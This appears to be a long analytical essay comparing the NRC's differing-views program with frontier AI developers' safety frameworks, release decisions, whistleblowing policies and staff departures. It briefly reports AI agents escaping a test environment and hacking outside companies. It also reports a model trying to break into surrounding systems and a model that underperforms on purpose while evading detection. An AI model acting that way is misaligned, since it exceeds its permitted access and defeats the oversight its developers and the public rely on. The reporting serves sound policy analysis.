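Few employees use the formal routes. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, but staff file a combined total of about ten non-concurrences and DPOs or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) warns against reading much into such numbers, since filings can fall because supervisors listen better or because staff have given up.

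The share of DPOs that succeed would also be a poor measure. If the responsible manager agrees with the dissenter at the start, the two can settle and the dissenter withdraws the DPO. Most cases that reach a formal ruling are therefore ones in which the manager already disagreed. A low success rate among them could result from either biased managers or good early settlements.

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders, and sorted them into 24 categories, including trust, independence, objectivity and the time taken. He then compared the concerns with the agency's tracking data, which confirmed that both procedures were slow but contained nothing that could confirm or refute the other complaints.

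Fear of reprisal is even harder to measure. Harrison wrote that some employees may keep quiet because they expect "negative consequences", and others because they do not trust the agency to reach the right decision. The NRC surveys its staff about this and completed a separate study of reprisal in June 2018. Under the 2023 directive, the Inspector General tries to supply counts of reprisal complaints, investigations and proven cases when the agency asks, but these counts leave out anyone who was too worried to file a DPO.

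After comparing the NRC with other organisations, Harrison recommended that it have an ombudsman to help resolve disputes informally and that it make differing opinions more visible. The Food and Drug Administration, NASA and the drug company Pfizer all had such an ombudsman, and the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. The Federal Aviation Administration limited formal non-concurrence to serious operational or legal concerns and flaws in procedure. Senior NRC managers agreed in 2018 that they should not restrict access in this way.

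### The case for a faster procedure

To address the delays, Congress used the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, to tell the NRC to update the procedure so that effects on decisions and schedules are "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". Six years earlier, Harrison had found broad support inside the agency for a similar principle. Executive Order 14300, which also led to the proposal to drop ALARA, added pressure for speed in 2025.

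*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) draws on a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials. Some said that DPOs could take years and divert specialists from more important work. One blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff". But another said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO", and a former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without DPOs. Of the 26 former positions listed for the officials, 20 were commissioner or management posts and one was an engineering post. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which published the report, wants the United States to build more reactors.

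A non-concurrence can delay a draft that an applicant is waiting for, but a DPO contests a decision that the NRC has already made, and that decision can stay in force during the review, as it did at Diablo Canyon. PG&E kept its plant running throughout, so the delay hurt Peck more than the company.

### The March 2026 revision

The NRC introduced its revised Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026. Nuclear News gives the old and new times:

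| Procedure | Before, in business days | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11 to 15 |
| DPO | 135 (a goal the NRC did not always meet) | 11 to 21 |

A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the agency spends more effort on the higher-ranked ones. Staff also check whether the NRC has dealt with the same issue before, though the 2023 directive already excluded repeated objections without significant new information. The employees who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, which is sensible because reviewers used to fit these cases around their normal work.

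Mike King, the executive director, said that many past objections were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The NRC had tried the new process on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence about DPOs. The old schedule for DPOs allowed 75 days for the panel alone. A panel that needs information from a plant's owner, as Peck's did, could easily use up 21 days waiting for it.

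The ranking may cause more trouble than the deadline. In a threshold dispute, the employee often objects because the agency considers a risk too small to matter. As one former commissioner told the workshop, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder." If the screener applies the agency's view of the risk, the objection gets a low rank and a brief review before anyone has tested that view. Peck's objection would probably have ranked low, since he agreed that there was no immediate danger. The NRC could reduce the problem by letting dissenters appeal the ranking to a specialist outside the responsible office.

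As staff leave, the NRC may have trouble finding panel members who know the subject, have time for the case and had no part in the disputed decision. Lutz and Cole report that nearly a third of the staff were already eligible to retire in 2025 and that many senior leaders had recently left. One participant said, "The exodus of quality talent scares the hell out of me."

### What a dissenter can expect

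The managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees should be able to state their views and get a formal response. Peck got a written response in which the executive director explained why he disagreed, and outsiders could check that reasoning against Peck's argument. The AEC never gave Gofman and Tamplin a comparable response.

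An employee who mainly wants a different decision has a weaker position. Managers can read a careful dissent, answer it and carry on as before, and any appeal stays inside the agency. The procedure is set out in an internal directive that the NRC can rewrite, as it did in March 2026, and the laws that protect nuclear workers from retaliation do not give them a say in policy. An employee who thinks the agency's present aim of enabling nuclear technology is leading it to accept too much risk can file a differing professional opinion, but the leaders responsible for carrying out that aim will make the final ruling.

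## How AI developers set risk thresholds, and why safety staff have left

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities require stronger safeguards, delay or a halt. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and their leaders or internal committees decide when a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Since 2020, a number of people who worked on these risks have resigned, and some have founded competing companies.

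### What counts as a threshold

A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model can do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Another threshold covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If better hardware and software together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

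This definition is unusually exact, but Anthropic has revised it twice since introducing it in February 2026. In April it clarified that the definition refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

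OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is also built on capability levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

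| Company | Who decides | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Those two propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that elects most of its members |
| OpenAI | The company's leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | The company |
| Google DeepMind | An internal body that must approve a written safety case before wide release | The company |

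The details about OpenAI's leaders come from AiNews, which reports that they are expected to follow the group's advice. Those about Google DeepMind come from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic has an extra requirement that the board and the trust both approve if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, and this criticism largely applies to OpenAI and Anthropic too.

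### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

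OpenAI revealed on 21 July that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its systems.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had a Critical capability. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

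In further tests, Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark that asks a model to exploit known flaws. The model might have seen those problems in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold.

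In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Testers had also given both models very hard tasks and a chance to break into surrounding systems instead. The predecessor, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning.

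The evidence for the first decision is strong, although a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The second decision is much harder to check because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI announced the 91.5 percent refusal rate without naming a minimum that Astra had to reach. The model's refusals were only one layer of protection, so the other 8.5 percent of requests would not all have succeeded. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could avoid detection.

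A cautious specialist could have accepted all these results and still wanted to wait. The disagreement would have been over where to set the risk threshold, since nobody had broken a rule.

OpenAI had also changed its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it replaced this promise with the present levels, and added that it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival already had a similar one on the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written at the time, noted that the company had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. OpenAI did much of that work in August 2026, when it already had the model.

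### Why a capability threshold is not a dose limit

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer takes on further duties. The threshold resembles the NRC's proposed requirement to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year. Crossing the threshold does not break a rule, whereas exceeding a dose limit at a nuclear plant does. The AI counterpart of a dose limit would be the amount of risk allowed to remain after safeguards, which the frameworks describe in phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "a strong argument".

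Those phrases would be hard to replace with a number because AI has no unit like the rem, which means the same thing at Hanford as in Kerala and lets regulators add up doses across a population. Anthropic used to schedule some of its tests by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software, but that measures what goes into a model rather than the public's exposure. In 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three other measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help outsiders follow the pace of development, but nobody can multiply them by a risk factor to get expected deaths.

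AI risk also has no agreed dose-response curve. Radiation scientists argued about how to extrapolate from data on Japanese atomic bomb survivors to lower doses, but no AI catastrophe has provided comparable data to extrapolate from.

Biology is the risk area that comes closest to having numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with human specialists on laboratory problems. Astra scored 56 percent on a virology test, where OpenAI took 31 percent as a strong expert's score. On a test of errors in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41 percent, below the expert mark of 54 percent. It passed the expert mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. None of these scores measures the chance that somebody will use the model to make a weapon.

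Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Weinberg's experiment with 8 billion mice was impossibly large, but it would not have had this problem, because what it tested would not have changed before it ended.

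The third difference is that AI has no outside body whose risk limits everyone accepts, whereas governments mostly accepted the radiation limits recommended by the ICRP and the NCRP. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve company policies that deal with accountability and eight that set conditions for halting development. Each company chose its own conditions. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still write them.

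Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can require considerable judgment, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

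Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. Anyone applying the threshold therefore has to choose between assessing the current model and assessing the trend, a choice that an inspector measuring radiation doses does not face.

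### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

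Field concluded that people who want to communicate these risks should start with the basic concepts. That may help, but the survey cannot show that learning the concepts makes experts worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Field also found that experts fall into two groups, which is more informative. Gofman and Bond both thought radiation could cause cancer but disagreed about how much. Field's two groups disagree about what kind of thing AI is, so a better estimate of one number would not settle their dispute.

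Agreement on a general principle can also hide a dispute over thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Astra's developers and their critics could all have agreed with that statement while disagreeing about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

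### Who left, and what they said

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. People often attribute the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. His explanation was about direction and trust. Specific arguments over risk probably lay behind it, but this is an inference.

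The departures of 2024 came with clearer complaints. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team needed computing power roughly as Tamplin needed staff, although Leike did not describe the shortage as a punishment.

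Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Many observers saw his exit as a protest because he had joined the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier. They may be right, but he did not give that reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability.

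Kokotajlo could speak because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper's 2024 article in Vox, reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo said his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

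Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made them the same promise.

A former employee's silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. The terms also restrained staff more effectively than anything the AEC tried. When Livermore's managers edited one paper, a public quarrel followed, but a secret agreement leaves no edited text to show that anyone was restrained. Anthropic's current policy rules out non-disparagement clauses that would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

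Later departures are harder to classify. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. He wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that no leading developer was ready for such AI. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

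In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and described the closure as a routine reorganisation. Such a closure may be a retreat from safety work or only a change in structure. Knowing whether the team's members kept their computing power and their influence over releases would be more useful than knowing that the team closed.

That same month Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, not over catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, also resigned. In his letter he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, and described how hard it was, at Anthropic and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. He left fifteen days before Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, but he did not link the two in his letter.

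### The promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, traces the commitment through every version until Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026.

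The company's published reasons were that its thresholds had been too ambiguous to persuade governments or rivals to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also expected to be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a study by the RAND research institute which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

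This last point does not justify the change by itself, because the old policy already required a company that could not build the safeguards to stop. Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

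The argument is coherent, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably do. It also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it made the change openly, unlike the AEC's commissioners when they shelved their staff's limits in October 1969. Still, the change was a real loss for employees who had joined because of the promise.

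Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and no rival will soon catch up, or if every leading rival can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In a close race where at least one rival is careless, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, it promises only to "strongly consider pausing".

### The letter and the statement

By the summer of 2026, many employees wanted a way out of this race. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to a list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day later, including senior executives.

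The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, and adds that the signers disagreed among themselves. Broad support was possible because the letter did not ask anyone to stop. Dario Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

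Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. This is odd because chief executives in their field had endorsed the position, whereas the colleagues who agreed with Gofman only in private had a hostile employer to fear. The list does not include the signers' reasons. Some may have worked at companies that had not endorsed the position, or worried about future employers.

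In November the Center for AI Safety, an outside research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the dropped promise. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. These groups very likely disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, but they could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings.

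Anthropic answers this charge with the argument it made in February, that stopping alone would leave the race to less careful companies. But on 30 November, twelve days after the statement, it did slow down alone in one respect. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

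The pause is better evidence of sincerity than another essay, because delaying products costs money. But the danger behind Anthropic's research threshold comes largely from models that a company uses internally to build newer models, and pausing general release does not by itself stop this use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy proposal on the speed of research.

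### Rivals, and executives who share the worry

AI specialists have more bargaining power than the AEC's did, because an employer that ignores them may lose them to a competitor. Gofman could not leave Livermore and build a safer reactor, but Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of resigning, and Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

Hirschman's worry that the best critics leave first is more serious for AI developers, because critics who leave can also speed up the race. Amodei's group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became another leading developer. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, and that competition exists partly because its founders left OpenAI. They can reply that OpenAI would have faced other competitors anyway, and that these would have cared less about safety, but nobody can test that claim.

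A larger difference between the two cases is the executives' position. The AEC's leaders never asked for nuclear power to slow down. Gofman's estimate of 16,000 cancers made news because the AEC had told the public that its limits were safe. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI brings serious risks and that their size depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. A safety researcher who resigns from Anthropic and warns of catastrophe is largely repeating what its chief executive has said.

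People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about whether one company's restraint would reduce it. That depends on what rivals and foreign governments would do, and expertise in AI gives a safety researcher no special authority on that. Such a dispute can also turn personal quickly. The AEC's critics could dispute its figures, but a critic who accepts an executive's account of the risk and still objects to the company's conduct will end up questioning the executive's sincerity.

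The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could bind every plant at once. When the AEC proposed its design objectives in 1971, a utility could meet them without fearing that a competitor would gain by ignoring them. No AI developer can count on that today, which is why "Pacing the Frontier" addressed its request to the government instead of its signers' employers.

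## What happens to a safety objection inside an AI company

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks it should not release its new model yet. She accepts the test results, and the company has followed its own safety framework, but she considers the remaining risk too high. Her dispute is over how much risk to accept, so she has no fraud or broken promise to report. Her options depend on the company's internal reporting policy, which most AI companies do not publish.

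OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. The new version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has separate tracks for misconduct and for what OpenAI calls AI Safety Concerns. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its rules on other misconduct were still private, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI staff who want to raise concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by January 2026, though Google and Meta have public codes of conduct and Meta has a website for reports.

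Most of what outsiders know about the private policies comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Companies answered multiple-choice questions about their reporting rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond.

| Company | Public policy | What it covers | Where a plain disagreement goes | Time limit for an answer |
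|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct, framework breaches and disagreement over risk | The Compliance team | None stated |
| Anthropic | For framework breaches only | All three, by its own account | A staff forum for safety suggestions | Not public |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | All three, by its own account | Several officials, or the board | 90 days, by its own account |
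| Meta | Code of conduct | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | No | Breaches of the law, by its own account | Outside the policy | None |

The Future of Life Institute also scored the policies on individual points, each out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores predate the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish.

### What OpenAI's review decides

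OpenAI expects the researcher to argue her case first in the ordinary meetings about the launch, because safety questions take a lot of context to judge. That is a fair reason, since a compliance officer would struggle to interpret a virology test. If the meetings don't resolve her objection, or she feels uncomfortable speaking in them, she can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous Integrity Line.

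Compliance then consults specialists on whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Because this is a question about procedure, if the company's leaders have seen all the test results and decided to go ahead, Compliance can conclude that the right people made the decision and close the matter without anyone reconsidering the risk. It can also pass the objection to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says none of this is a formal investigation.

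Compliance at OpenAI will tell the researcher when the review has ended, but it does not have to give reasons or put anything in writing. An NRC employee with a similar objection would get a panel's report and a written ruling.

OpenAI makes firmer promises to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge their reports within two business days and normally to send an update within 30 days. It may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after some cases, including those about retaliation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists these deadlines among the main improvements, but the policy states them only for misconduct reports.

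The weaker track also covers some rule violations. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among AI Safety Concerns. A team that skipped a required test by mistake, or because it interpreted the framework loosely, might therefore never face a formal investigation.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers the researcher even though nobody has broken a rule, because it protects staff who reasonably believe that a safety concern needs more attention. AIWI warns, however, that she may be unable to enforce this promise in court, because American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.

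### Turning a disagreement into a breach

Anthropic lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The researcher's objection belongs in the forum because she isn't alleging a violation.

A safety employee could try to present her objection to a model's release as a report of a violation. The frameworks use phrases such as "a strong argument", so she could claim that the argument for releasing the model is weak and therefore fails the company's own test. But reports of violations go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether the safeguards are good enough. The officer would be judging an objection to a decision he helped make, much as the head of an NRC office normally rules on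 a dissent from that office's work.

Google DeepMind described the most generous terms. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to regulators or other outside parties. Job applicants cannot compare these terms with other employers' because the detailed rules are private. Ninety days is also a long time in this industry. If someone had objected to Astra on the day of OpenAI's first public warning, an answer 90 days later would have come two months after the release.

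All four companies that answered these questions said they accept anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify users of its Integrity Line, and can exchange messages with them without learning who they are. Anonymous reporting works best for simple facts, such as a forged record. An objection to a release is usually a long technical argument, and if only six people know the test results, their manager can probably guess who wrote it. An anonymous objector also can't defend her argument when the leaders meet to discuss it.

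### Boards and Anthropic's trust

If the company's leaders reject the objection, the board is the last authority inside the company. At OpenAI, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. In the survey a few months earlier, OpenAI had said that staff could take reports to a board member or committee, but the 2026 policy does not list the board as a place to report.

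An unusual body above Anthropic's management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from a profitable release. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except electing that board majority. They lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

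The researcher would have trouble using any of this, because the channels Anthropic has described do not lead to the trust. Reports of violations go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern the officer. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder like the president and the chief executive. The people who would hear her objection therefore belong to the group that holds the controlling share.

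The trust could elect new directors if the board kept ignoring good warnings. That threat may influence the company's leaders over several years, but it is poorly suited to contesting a single release. The trustees would also have to know about the dispute. They might learn of it from Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk, if the reports mention it. Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

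Some Google DeepMind staff want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company's London office, which has about 1,200 employees, will soon vote on a union whose organisers are seeking this right. Their main concern is military use, especially by Israel in Gaza, rather than catastrophic accidents. But the same right would let the researcher refuse to work on a release without having to persuade a manager that her estimate of the risk was correct. Her refusal would not stop the release unless enough of her colleagues refused too.

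### Taking the objection outside

OpenAI's staff may report a concern to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, but they may not take it to the press. The policy classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct, with narrow exceptions where European law requires them. In the survey, OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protects outside disclosures, in response to a question that listed accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of recipients. The note OpenAI attached to its answer mentioned only government agencies, which describes the policy more accurately.

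Outside evaluators are a harder case, because some staff have to share information with them for their work. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

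OpenAI rejects this account. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not said what they shared or with whom. It may have good evidence and good reasons for keeping it private, but outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

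OpenAI protects employees who raise concerns and punishes those who mishandle information, and it decides which of these an employee has done. The staff who remain have to decide how openly to talk to the next evaluator without knowing how the company will judge them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council in a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". A written rule on what staff may show an evaluator, and who must approve it, would make that line clearer. It would also help OpenAI to prove a real breach.

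In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Almost nobody could prove the absence of retaliation either, so a company that acted fairly may have trouble clearing its name.

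### The four requests of 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. As Sayidali and colleagues note, laws that protect people who report illegal conduct did not help, because the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles.

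| Request | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly at Google DeepMind |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: anonymous lines exist, but those at OpenAI and Anthropic lead to company officials |
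| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Disputed, especially at OpenAI |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met in OpenAI's policy, apart from the exceptions in European law |

Progress on the first request has been uneven. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's researchers were petitioning their managers to remove a clause that bars them from criticising the company even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. Google said it does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. One employee thought the only purpose of an unenforceable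 clause was "to basically intimidate people". If Google does not plan to enforce the clause against former staff, it would lose little by releasing them in writing, as OpenAI did with most of its own in 2024.

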